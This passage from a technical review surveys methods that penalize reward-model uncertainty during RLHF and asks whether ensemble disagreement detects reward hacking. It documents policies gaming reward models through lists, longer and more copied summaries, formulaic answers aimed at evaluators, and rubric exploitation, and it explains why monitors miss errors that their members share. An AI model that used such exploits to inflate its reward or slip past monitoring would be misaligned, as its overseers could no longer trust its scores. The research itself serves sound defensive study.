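| Same uncertainty, separate penalty per response | 36%–24.5% | 67%–30% |
| Penalty from three smaller reward models | 43%–30.5% | 77%–20% |
| Penalty from LoRA ensemble | 65.5%–19% | 84%–16% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5%–30.5% | 74%–17% |

Much of AdvPO's gain on summaries came from the reference responses. Giving them to ordinary PPO cut AdvPO's lead from 57 points to 16, and AdvPO without them lost badly to the full method. The ensemble comparison used three 3-billion-parameter models against one 7-billion-parameter model to match total size, so it doesn't show that last-layer uncertainty beats an ensemble of full-sized models.

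### Penalties without reinforcement learning

DPO trains on fixed pairs and has no separate reward to lower, so Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, put the penalty into its loss. If the reward is r − u, the loss for a pair becomes

−log σ(implied gap + u(preferred) − u(rejected))

A very uncertain preferred response makes the argument larger and the policy's update from that pair smaller. When both responses are equally uncertain, their uncertainty terms cancel, leaving the ordinary DPO loss. The main version avoids this by multiplying the reward by exp(−u/τ), where τ is a constant.

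Multiplying rewards by a factor that falls with uncertainty can make a bad response look better, since a reward of −2 multiplied by 0.5 becomes −1. Preference data don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale, so which rewards are negative is arbitrary. In the resulting DPO loss, the factor exp(u/τ) multiplies each response's implied reward. This makes updates for uncertain responses larger at the start of training, when the policy still equals the reference policy. The updates shrink only later, as the gap between the implied rewards grows.

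The experiment used GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) and five small reward models that were right on 67% of test pairs. On 500 prompts, the average reward was −0.001 for DPO, 0.021 for the best subtractive version and 0.099 for the best multiplicative version, each with an uncertainty of about 0.011. The average factor in that multiplicative version was about 1.3, so larger early steps may explain part of the gain.

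The same ensemble produced both the uncertainty estimates and the final scores, so the test could not reveal overoptimization. On the 50 most uncertain prompts, the ensemble even scored the human-preferred responses (−0.350) lower than responses from ordinary DPO (−0.271).

### Penalizing unfamiliar responses in best-of-n

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) replace disagreement with a measure of novelty. They train a small network to predict the internal features that a frozen reward model computes for typical responses from the policy. The network tends to predict poorly on unusual responses, and its squared error becomes the penalty. This reverses an exploration technique that gives an agent a bonus for reaching states that a similar network predicts badly.

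They sampled up to 512 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The predictor trained only on answers to GSM8K's training questions, and the other two test sets contain harder problems:

| Selection rule | GSM8K: best, final | MATH-500: best, final | BigBench-Hard: best, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Novelty penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
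| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

"Best" is the highest accuracy at any number of samples, and "final" is the accuracy at 512 samples. The penalty prevented most of the decline in accuracy on GSM8K. On the harder sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked best, which is as much evidence that the reward model was weak as that the penalty was useful.

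In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first among 1,000 answers to a question about laundry, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. That answer also lacked the required format for the final number, so some of the improvement may come from filtering out badly formatted answers. Such filtering would help less on open-ended tasks.

Larger predictors roughly halved the prediction error but gave lower final accuracy than small ones (78.4–80.2%, against 81.3–82.2%). Yu and colleagues explain that a powerful predictor also reconstructs the features of unfamiliar responses, so its error no longer marks them as unusual. Accuracy was also much lower, at most 74.9%, when the predictor predicted the features of a random network instead of the reward model's.

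### Changing the size of the update

Some recent methods adjust how strongly each response affects the policy. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from algorithms that sample several responses per prompt and compute each one's advantage, its score minus the group's average. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, so an error in the sign pushes the policy the wrong way. Their method, SignCert-PO, calculates how far the reward head's weights would have to move to flip the sign:

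Δ = |advantage| / (distance of the response's features from the group's average)

It then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. Suppose two responses each have an advantage of 1, and their features lie at distances 2 and 10 from the average, giving Δ values of 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the multipliers are 0.6 and −1, so the policy learns less from the nearer response and becomes less likely to produce the farther one. A constant offset in the rewards cancels because the advantage is already a difference.

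The researchers set ε so that a fixed share of each batch, 40% in one experiment, gets a negative multiplier. This share stays the same however reliable the reward model is. The table shows how often a gold model preferred the policy's response to a reference response:

| Policy and task | No uncertainty method | Ensemble variance penalty | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 21.0% | 6.1% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
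| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 66.9% | 59.6% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 63.6% | 38.1% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, summaries | 89.9% | 81.8% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions | 26.9% | 38.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, instructions | 42.3% | 46.9% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

The ensemble penalty worsened results on all four summary tests and improved them on both instruction tests. Its three members were smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size similar, but using larger members didn't fix the problem with the smallest policy. SignCert-PO helped most where the reward model was weak or had little preference data. With the larger Qwen policy on summaries, its advantage over using no uncertainty method was within the variation between runs.

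Banerjee and colleagues ask a different question: how likely is the trained policy to be worse than the one it started from? They assume that each score equals the true reward plus normally distributed noise. For small policy changes, they prove that the safest update is proportional to

(r − c) / variance

where c is the prompt's average score, with more weight on the less uncertain responses. For A and B from the first table, this gives −0.29 and +0.29. B still wins, but if both responses had A's variance, the same half-point gap would give ±62.5. Uncertainty makes the update smaller without making B count as worse.

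In simulations with 100 possible responses and known variances, the policy ended up worse than its starting point 19.0% of the time with no adjustment and 6.7% with the optimal update. Subtracting the variance gave 19.8% at λ = 0.1 and 33.0% at λ = 1. The penalty did badly there because it moves the policy toward low-variance responses whether or not they are good.

The practical version, RAPO, uses the adjusted score in PPO with an ensemble of 20 reward models. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the risk of ending up worse was 5–7%, compared with 28–64% for ordinary PPO and 27–62% for the variance penalty with λ = 0.1. The gains were much smaller with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. A policy can have low risk by this measure even if it improves very little.

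RAPO also ignores correlations between responses, so the variance it divides by still includes offsets. The researchers measured slightly higher raw variance on reasoning than on chat, even though the ensemble members agreed far more closely about which answer was better on reasoning.

### What the penalties cost

The methods differ greatly in how much computation their uncertainty estimates need:

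| Method | Source of uncertainty | Extra training | Extra computation per sampled response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum or variance penalty | M reward models | M − 1 more models | M − 1 more passes |
| UP-RLHF | 5 LoRA adapters | Adapters with 1–5% of the model's parameters | A pass for each adapter |
| AdvPO | Last-layer features | None, but it needs the preference data | A small matrix calculation |
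| Penalized DPO | 5 reward models | 5 models | None, as they score a fixed dataset once |
| Novelty penalty | Prediction error | One small network and unlabelled responses | Similar to scoring the response |
| SignCert-PO | The reward head | None | Almost none |
| RAPO | 20 reward models | 19 more models | 19 more passes |

AdvPO's uncertainty estimates take little compute, but its optimization procedure slows training. In tests by Ono and colleagues, AdvPO's training steps took about 50% longer than ordinary ones, while SignCert-PO added almost no time.

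Every penalty also suppresses some good answers. If an unusual answer has a mean score 1 point higher than a routine one and a variance 3 higher, its penalized score is lower whenever λ is above one third, even if it is the better answer. A policy trained this way will tend toward familiar answers, and the novelty penalty encourages this most explicitly.

The penalty strength λ is hard to set without a gold reward. Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings by its gold win rate, which a developer working with real human preferences can't do. The right λ also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so λ has to be halved to keep the same choices. A penalty on the standard deviation, as in UP-RLHF, doesn't need this adjustment.

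A policy can also find responses for which the estimate wrongly indicates high confidence. This could happen with SignCert-PO because, when the head is linear, Δ depends only on the angle between the head's weights and the response's deviation from the average features, not on the deviation's size. A response that exaggerates exactly the features that the head rewards therefore gets the highest possible Δ, however extreme it is. The KL penalty doesn't depend on the reward model's confidence, so it still limits such a response. When Ono and colleagues reduced the KL coefficient to 0.001, the gold reward collapsed both with and without SignCert-PO.

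## Experiments on whether disagreement predicts reward hacking

A penalty on disagreement works as intended only if ensemble members disagree most on the responses where a policy is exploiting the reward model. A better final policy doesn't prove that they do, because averaging the members' scores can improve a policy by itself. Suppose four members make independent, normally distributed errors with the same variance on every response. Averaging their scores halves the typical error, but their disagreement on a response gives no information about whether its average score is too high, because the mean and variance of a normal sample are statistically independent.

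To test whether disagreement predicts reward hacking, researchers have to compare the ensemble's disagreement with the error in the reward score on each response. Few have done so, and most of the evidence about hacked responses is indirect.

### Disagreement and error on ordinary summaries

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained ensembles of reward models on human comparisons of summaries. All members of an ensemble started from the same pretrained language model, which had between 117 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Each member got a new, randomly initialized output layer, and fine-tuning updated the entire network. To make the members differ more, they gave each comparison an equal chance of counting double or not at all in each member's training.

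Their first experiment used a 417-million-parameter ensemble to choose which comparisons to label. The program repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and requested the human label for one of them, up to 4,096 labels. One strategy chose the comparison on which the members' predictions varied most. Another picked a member at random and followed its preferences, and a third chose the comparison with a predicted probability closest to 50%. Over five training seeds, none of the three strategies was significantly better than choosing at random.

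The third strategy may have failed because raters often split on such comparisons, which makes their labels noisy. Disagreement should avoid that problem, so its failure is more surprising. It could still have a benign explanation, such as all the comparisons being about equally informative.

In a second experiment, Gleave and Irving measured the uncertainty estimates directly. They trained one reward model on all the human data and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities, so the true probability was known for every comparison. The error was the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the true probabilities. The rank correlation between this error and the variance across members was 0.25 for three members and 0.36 for 42, the best result in the paper.

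A rank correlation of 0.36 is only slightly better than no correlation. If disagreement and error are related roughly as in a bivariate normal distribution, then out of two random comparisons, the one with more disagreement has the larger error about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. In their view, staying close to that model lets fine-tuning succeed with few labels but also keeps the members alike. They did not train members from separate pretraining runs, so this explanation remained a conjecture.

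They also suggest that ensembles of thousands might give adequate estimates. I doubt it, because by the formula given earlier, the relative sampling error of the variance falls from 100% with three members to 22% with 42, so 42 members already remove most of the noise that a larger ensemble could. The experiment covers only summaries, and no policy had optimized them, so it concerns reward-model errors in general and not hacking.

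### Separate pretraining makes more errors visible

Eisenstein and colleagues made the missing comparison using their reward models from five separate pretraining runs. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries consistent with the article. For the third task, the reward came from models trained to judge whether one text follows from another. The researchers evaluated the resulting policies with a larger model trained on the same preference data. Because it might share the reward models' errors, they also used a prompted PaLM 2 model that had not been trained on those data.

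In one test, a reward model chose the best of n summaries, and other reward models then scored its choice. These are the average scores for models with 3 billion parameters:

| Samples | Model that chose | Others from the same pretraining run | Models from other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

The gap between the first and last columns grows from 0.15 at two samples to 0.53 at 64, so disagreement increases with optimization. Scores from models in the same run show about half of that gap. But scores from models in other runs still show 76% of the chosen response's apparent gain at 64 samples. Some of this gain is real and some may be shared error, and we can't separate the two from the scores alone.

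The fall in agreement during RLHF, described earlier, may not be a reliable warning of reward hacking. The researchers measured agreement by how similarly the models ranked five responses to each prompt. A policy's responses may become more alike as training proceeds, and similar responses are harder to rank consistently even if no new errors appear.

Each of these policies also optimized a single reward model. Exploiting that model's errors pushes its score away from the other models' scores, which raises disagreement. A policy trained on the average of five members gains only a fifth as much from an error in one of them, so training is more likely to lead it to exploit errors they all share. However, Coste and colleagues found that variance grew when a policy optimized the average, so disagreement may still signal reward hacking in that case.

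### Better policies, but little help from the spread

The next table shows how often the larger evaluator preferred each best-of-n policy's chosen response to one from the starting policy. The reward models again have 3 billion parameters.

| Reward | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
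| Five pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |

Ensembles helped, and those with separately pretrained members helped most. Evaluations with PaLM 2 confirmed this advantage on summaries, but on dialogue the differences between ensembles were not significant. Subtracting the standard deviation made the results slightly worse.

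Reinforcement learning puts more pressure on the reward. Here are the evaluator's scores for summarization policies trained on the smallest reward models, with 220 million parameters, at three strengths β of the KL penalty:

| Reward | β = 0.1 | β = 0.03 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| Fine-tuning seeds, mean | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| Fine-tuning seeds, mean minus standard deviation | −0.36 | −0.39 | −1.19 |
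| Pretraining seeds, mean | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |
| Pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.96 |

With the weakest KL penalty, every policy got much worse, though ensembles reduced the damage. If disagreement reliably identified hacked responses, subtracting it should have helped most here. It helped a little with fine-tuning seeds but hurt with the more diverse pretraining seeds. On dialogue, the corresponding disagreement penalty cut the pretraining ensemble's score from 1.22 to 0.64 at β = 0.025, the weakest KL setting for models of this size. Each setting has only one figure, so the smaller differences could be noise.

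Larger reward models avoided this collapse according to the evaluator trained on the same data. With PaLM 2 as the judge, however, win rates fell as some policies moved further from the starting point. An evaluator trained on the same preferences can evidently miss some of the hacking.

### Hacks that survive the ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for specific habits that policies acquired during RLHF. They trained policies on the average of five separately pretrained reward models, with 770 million parameters each, and on each of the five alone. They found five hacks:

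- Assistant answers turned into lists. The share of answers in list form rose to about 50% with the ensemble and with three of its members, compared with about 8% in the preference data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- Reddit summaries copied more from the original post. The longest run of copied text also doubled.
- News summaries became shorter.
- News summaries left out more of the numbers.

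The preference data explain only the direction of some of these changes. Raters slightly preferred longer Reddit summaries and more copying, but the trained policies took both far beyond anything in the data. Lists, however, were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. Very short news summaries easily avoid factual errors, which may be why ensembles of either kind helped little on that task.

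Policies trained on different members developed similar habits, which is strong evidence that the members share errors. The experiment compared the policies' outputs, not the members' variance on each hacked response, so it doesn't give a detection rate.

They attribute this to RLHF moving the policy into regions where all the ensemble members extrapolate in the same wrong way. Ensembles often estimate uncertainty well near a decision boundary, where small differences between members change the answer, but underestimate it far from the training data.

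A simplified reward shows how this can happen. Suppose raters prefer slightly longer summaries within the range of lengths in the data, and three members learn to add 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 points for each extra word. A summary 10 words longer than usual gets a bonus of 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2 points, and one 100 words longer gets 8, 10 or 12. The standard deviation grows from 0.2 to 2 but is still a fifth of the average bonus, and all three members score the longer summary higher.

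Subtracting one standard deviation therefore leaves 80% of the bonus at any length. A variance penalty with λ = 0.5 eventually outweighs the bonus, because variance grows with the square of the length, but the penalized score keeps rising until the summary is 250 words longer than usual.

The members agree on the slope because the same comparisons determine it. The data don't determine where the preference for length should end, and members with the same architecture and similar pretraining are likely to extend the trend in similar ways. Real networks are not linear, but their members can still learn the same curve. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that Monte Carlo dropout and epistemic neural networks may have the same weakness, since neither measures distance from the training data.

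### Evaluators from four model families

Ensemble members from different companies might seem less likely to extrapolate in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) tested such a group on the GSM8K mathematics problems. The policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote solutions, and an evaluator received each solution with the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the log probability that the evaluator gave to "Yes".

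With the policy as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, although the reward was computed without the correct answers. When training continued long past that point, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer or asserting that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

The researchers then averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators: the policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but the same late collapse followed. According to Rentschler and Roberts, the policy had again found templates to which most of the evaluators would assign high probability.

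They did not measure disagreement, but their reward, the average log-probability of "Yes", penalizes it. If three evaluators give "Yes" 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the reward is the same as if all four gave it 31%. A policy therefore can't earn a high reward by persuading only three evaluators. This makes the failure more informative than it would be if the reward averaged probabilities, though one evaluator was the policy itself, and SmolLM had already given misleading rewards when used alone.

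A small amount of outside information worked better than the extra evaluators. In runs where the policy evaluated itself, the researchers added the correct answer to the evaluator's prompt for some of the questions. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of the questions and declined only slightly when they did it for 1%. This fits the earlier proof that the members' scores alone can't reveal a shared error.

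### Judge panels and rubrics

Many developers now train on rubrics, lists of criteria written for each prompt. A language model judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared the training judge with a panel of three stronger models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

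The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that answered medical and science questions. Its exploitation rate was calculated every 25 training steps. This rate is the weighted share of the criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
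| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

This is the best evidence that disagreement can track reward hacking. The measure is partly circular because it defines exploitation as disagreement with the panel, but HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, provided a separate check. With the weak judge, the policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas with the strong judge it was still improving at the end.

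The result depends on disagreement with much better judges, whereas in an ordinary reward ensemble no member is known to be more reliable than the others. The two training judges made similar kinds of mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a criterion, although the weak one made about seven times as many. Two weak judges might well have agreed on many of these errors.

Strong judges also missed the same problems when they used the same rubric. A panel of three models compared a policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B on medical questions to the model it started from. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points in completeness but lost 0.85 in factual correctness and 2.91 in conciseness.

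The rubrics put 90.2% of their weight on what an answer should contain and 8.6% on checking facts or avoiding faults. Adding more judges with the same rubric would have repeated this imbalance, but comparing verdicts with and without the rubric exposed it.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) also uses a stronger judge from another family and tracks the gap between the two judges' scores on unfamiliar prompts. It treats growth in this gap as the sign of hacking, since a constant bias in either judge would shift a curve without changing its shape. This method can still miss errors that both judges share. If both overrate length equally, both scores rise as the answers grow longer, and the gap stays the same.

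Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no judges. They generate responses with the rubric included in the policy's instructions, then measure how much less probable those responses are when the policy doesn't see the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric unprompted. Within each of the four main runs, this measure had a correlation of 0.91–0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of when that score did. It could help developers decide when to stop training, but they can't use it to identify individual hacked responses. The researchers ran only one training seed per setting.

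### Attempts to measure detection directly

In the workshop paper *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) measured the correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and the gap between proxy and true reward. They trained a 14-billion-parameter policy with DPO at three levels of conservatism, then optimized each version against three bootstrapped reward models, using accuracy on GSM8K as the true reward. They report that disagreement was positively correlated with the gap during training, most strongly for the most conservative policy.

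This result is weak evidence. The paper describes the three correlations only as "moderate", "higher" and "highest". It divides each reward by the size of its starting value before computing the gap, which reaches about −3 million in one case, probably because a starting value was close to zero. The gap is mostly negative, which means the proxy rose less than accuracy did, the opposite of hacking. Average disagreement and cumulative damage did rise together across the three settings, but with only three settings this would happen by chance one time in six.

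The mathematics audit in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, described earlier, is a cleaner test. Across 120 problems, its uncertainty penalty gave only one more correct answer than the plain average.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures disagreement among models and human annotators, and assumes that some function of this uncertainty bounds the error in the reward. A bias shared by all the models and annotators would make the error exceed that bound, unless the bound allowed large errors everywhere, which would make it of little use.

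A proper test would take responses from several stages of policy training and compare the ensemble's variance on each response with how much its average score overstates the response's quality. Researchers should make the comparison within each prompt, because hard prompts could otherwise raise both quantities and create a correlation that doesn't help identify hacked responses. They should also report the AUROC for separating hacked responses from ordinary ones.

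The main difficulty is getting reliable labels for hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a way to get them with a testbed that adds known biases to a judge, so researchers know in advance what the policy could exploit. The paper describes detection of this kind of hacking as largely unexplored.

### Outliers in a reward model's latent space

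An alternative is to look for responses that are unusual, whether or not several models disagree about them. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, extend InfoRM, a reward model that compresses each response into a random vector s before scoring it. Training maximizes

log-likelihood of the preferences − β · KL(distribution of s ‖ standard normal)

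The second term penalizes information in s, so training should keep mostly what helps predict preferences. Here β sets the strength of the compression.

To detect hacking, the researchers compute the mean μ and covariance Σ of these vectors for responses from the starting policy. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new response is

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

The squared Mahalanobis distance, D², gives a deviation more weight in directions where ordinary responses vary less. Suppose s has two independent coordinates with standard deviations of 2 and 0.1. A response one unit from the mean has D² = 0.25 if the deviation is along the first coordinate and D² = 100 if it is along the second. If the vectors are normally distributed, only 1% of ordinary responses have D² above 9.2, so only the second response is an outlier. The share of a policy's responses that are outliers measures how severe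 the hacking is.

Miao and colleagues tested this with four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled responses as hacked if they were overcautious, off-target, or verbose and repetitive. These responses were consistently much farther from the mean than normal ones. The share of outliers stayed low early in training and rose sharply later. With a standard reward model, GPT-4's preference for the trained policy also declined late in training.

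The method could catch some errors that all the reward models share. For example, a summary of unusual length may be far from the starting policy's responses even if every reward model overrates it. But the distance also increases when a policy improves in an unfamiliar way, and it would be small for a hack that resembles ordinary responses.

The detection evidence has weaknesses too. It consists largely of plots, which make it hard to judge how many hacked responses a given threshold would miss. GPT-4 checked for known kinds of hacking, so it could have missed a new kind. The researchers also transformed the vectors in a way that makes hacked responses stand out more, and removed extreme examples from the reference set to make its distribution closer to normal. Removing them probably shrinks Σ, so more than 1% of ordinary responses might exceed the threshold.

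The pattern did not hold for a standard reward model, whose outliers often weren't cases of hacking. To use outliers to detect hacking, a developer would have to train a reward model with this compression. Compression also can't remove a bias that helps predict the raters' choices, which fits InfoRM's failure in the *Alignment Tampering* experiments.

### When disagreement is likely to help

Some conditions have stronger evidence than others. In this table, "tested" means that an experiment measured the stated effect, which is often weaker evidence than showing that disagreement identifies hacked responses.

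| Condition | Effect on the signal | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy preference labels | Stronger | Inferred. Coste and colleagues found larger policy gains from ensembles with noisy labels, but did not test detection. |
| Scarce preference data | Stronger | Inferred from the classifiers of Jain and Bates, where resampling mattered most on the smallest dataset. |
| Separate pretraining | Stronger | Tested by Eisenstein and colleagues for disagreement and policy quality. Better detection of individual hacks is inferred. |
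| More members | Slightly stronger | Tested by Gleave and Irving on ordinary summaries. |
| Mild optimization | Stronger | Inferred from ensembles' gains under best-of-n and their failures under longer training. |
| Shared backbone or pretraining | Weaker | Tested for the amount of disagreement, including in the experiments on splitting a training run late. The effect on hack detection is inferred. |
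| Bias shared through data or instructions | Weaker | Tested through the five hacks and the rubric comparison, though neither measured an ensemble's variance. |
| Strong optimization | Weaker | Tested for the failure of averaged rewards by Eisenstein and colleagues and Rentschler and Roberts. A weaker link between disagreement and hacking is inferred. |

Noise helps only if it affects the members differently. Randomly flipped labels can make members disagree by leading each to learn different mistakes. But if most raters prefer confident answers whether or not they are right, every member learns the same preference, and more labels from those raters make the members agree on it more closely.

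## Detecting drift after deployment from model disagreement

After a model is deployed, the labels that would show whether its predictions are right arrive late or never. A drift monitor therefore has to detect a drop in accuracy from the unlabelled inputs alone. Testing whether the inputs have changed is easier, but many changes don't reduce accuracy.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use hospital records to show the difference between changes in data that make a model much worse and changes that don't. They trained a model on records from before 2018 to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days. Its performance barely fell on later records, although the share of patients who died varied between 2.95% and 4.50% across half-years. Another model, trained only on patients aged 18 to 52, got clearly worse as the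 share of patients over 85 increased. A useful monitor would raise an alarm only in the second case.

### Searching for a model that disagrees

Many models can fit the same training data about equally well, and an ordinary ensemble contains a few of them, found at random. Two earlier methods search for the well-fitting models that disagree most with the deployed model.

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) presents Detectron, a method that trains another classifier for each batch of new inputs. The classifier is trained on the original training data, with an extra term that rewards disagreeing with the deployed model on the new batch. For a batch of n inputs, this term is weighted by 1/(n + 1), so disagreeing on the whole batch counts for less than getting one more training example right. The classifier therefore disagrees mainly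 where it can do so without misclassifying training examples. Detectron trains up to five classifiers in turn, rewarding each for disagreeing only on the inputs where all the earlier ones agreed with the deployed model. It then records the share of the batch on which at least one classifier disagreed with the deployed model.

Such classifiers disagree somewhat even on familiar inputs. Ginsberg and his co-authors therefore run the same procedure on 100 batches of held-out familiar data and flag drift only if the new batch produces more disagreement than 95% of those batches. Training also has to be short, because after too many steps the classifiers disagree on nearly everything and the difference between familiar and new inputs disappears.

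Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use a similar search to bound the error itself. They train a simple classifier, the critic, to agree with the deployed model on familiar inputs and disagree on new ones. The disagreement discrepancy is the critic's disagreement rate on new inputs minus its rate on familiar ones, and

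error on new inputs ≤ error on familiar inputs + discrepancy + allowance for sampling

If the model is wrong on 5% of familiar inputs, and the critic disagrees with it on 4% of familiar inputs and 30% of new ones, the bound is 31% before the allowance. With 1,000 inputs of each kind and 99% confidence, the allowance adds 10.7 percentage points.

The bound assumes that the true labels don't produce a larger discrepancy than the critic does. In tests on 11 image datasets with ordinary training, it held in 98.9% of cases, while four existing estimators avoided underestimating the error in only 12–30%. The bound was also further from the true error, by 15 points on average compared with about 7 for the best estimators. It held in only 75% of cases when the model had been deliberately trained to give familiar and new inputs similar features. A critic that uses those features then has little way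 to disagree with the model on new inputs without also disagreeing on familiar ones.

### Replacing the search with samples

Both methods have to train a classifier for every new batch and need the original training data to do it. The monitor of Nguyen and colleagues, called D3M, draws its alternatives from a single trained network instead, which makes it a direct test of whether a compressed ensemble can do this job. It works in three steps:

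1. The developer trains a classifier whose last layer outputs a normal distribution over the raw class scores for each input. Averaging over this distribution gives the classifier's ordinary prediction.
2. Before deployment, the monitor draws a batch of held-out familiar inputs and samples 5,000 sets of predictions for it. For each set, it computes the share of predictions that differ from the ordinary ones, and it keeps the largest share. Repeating this for 1,000 batches gives the reference distribution.
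3. After deployment, the monitor computes the same figure for each batch of new inputs. The alarm sounds if the figure reaches the top α of the reference distribution, with α set to 10% in the main tests.

Monitoring needs only forward passes and no stored training data. The weakness is that only the last layer varies, and most sampled scores lead to the same answer as the ordinary prediction. To increase disagreement, the researchers draw each answer at random from the sampled probabilities instead of taking the most likely one.

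D3M therefore responds partly to ordinary confidence, which a student trained on an ensemble's average prediction also provides. Suppose the last layer had no spread at all and the network gave its chosen answer 90% probability on every familiar input. Random draws from its predictions would still differ from that answer 10% of the time. Across 5,000 sets of draws on a batch of 50 inputs, the largest share of differing draws would typically be about 28%. If confidence dropped to 80% on new inputs, that share would rise to about 42% and the alarm would sound, even though no plausible models disagreed.

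### What the guarantee covers

The paper's guarantees apply to an idealized two-class version that searches through every model that fits the training data about as well as the deployed one. A shift counts as harmful if any of these models disagrees with the deployed one more often on new inputs than on familiar ones. If none does, the false-alarm rate is at most α plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. If the highest disagreement rate among these models is higher on new inputs than on familiar ones, a large enough batch of new inputs will very probably trigger the alarm.

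Some harmful shifts meet neither condition. Suppose one alternative model disagrees with the deployed model on 2% of familiar inputs and 8% of new ones, and another disagrees on 10% of familiar inputs and 5% of new ones. The first alternative makes the shift harmful, but the highest disagreement rate falls from 10% to 8%, so even a very large batch won't reliably trigger the alarm. A more accurate deployed model helps because fewer alternatives then fit the data as well as it does.

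The definition of harm also includes shifts that don't reduce accuracy, since the deployed model may be right where the alternatives disagree with it. The paper gives a condition under which harm and a loss of accuracy coincide, but no real shift can satisfy it. Disagreement would have to rise by at least twice the total variation distance between familiar and new inputs, and it can never rise by more than that distance. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. The theory therefore limits false alarms only for shifts that don't increase disagreement.

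### Detection rates and false alarms

The tests used three tasks on which accuracy is known to fall: heart-disease records from other hospitals, tissue images from another hospital (Camelyon17), and new photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10. The table combines results from both papers and shows how often each method detected the shift.

| Task | Inputs per batch | Deep ensemble | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy | D3M |
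|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 10 | 13% | 24% | 45% | 38% |
| Heart disease | 50 | 64% | 82% | 100% | 69% |
| New photographs | 10 | 33% | 37% | 35% | 40% |
| New photographs | 50 | 68% | 83% | 92% | 74% |
| Tissue images | 10 | 14% | 97% | 97% | 89% |
| Tissue images | 50 | 82% | 96% | 100% | 99% |

The entropy version of Detectron compares the entropy of the classifiers' average predictions instead of counting disagreements. The results in the deep-ensemble column are also based on entropy. When Ginsberg and colleagues used the ordinary ensemble's disagreement, they detected only 13% of the tissue shifts at 50 inputs.

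D3M needs far less work after deployment than the other methods and looks competitive with them, but the comparison favours it. Its detection rates allow 10% false alarms, while the figures that Nguyen and colleagues give for the other methods are identical to those in the Detectron paper, which allowed only 5%. Nguyen and colleagues also leave out Detectron's entropy version, which beat D3M in five of the table's six rows.

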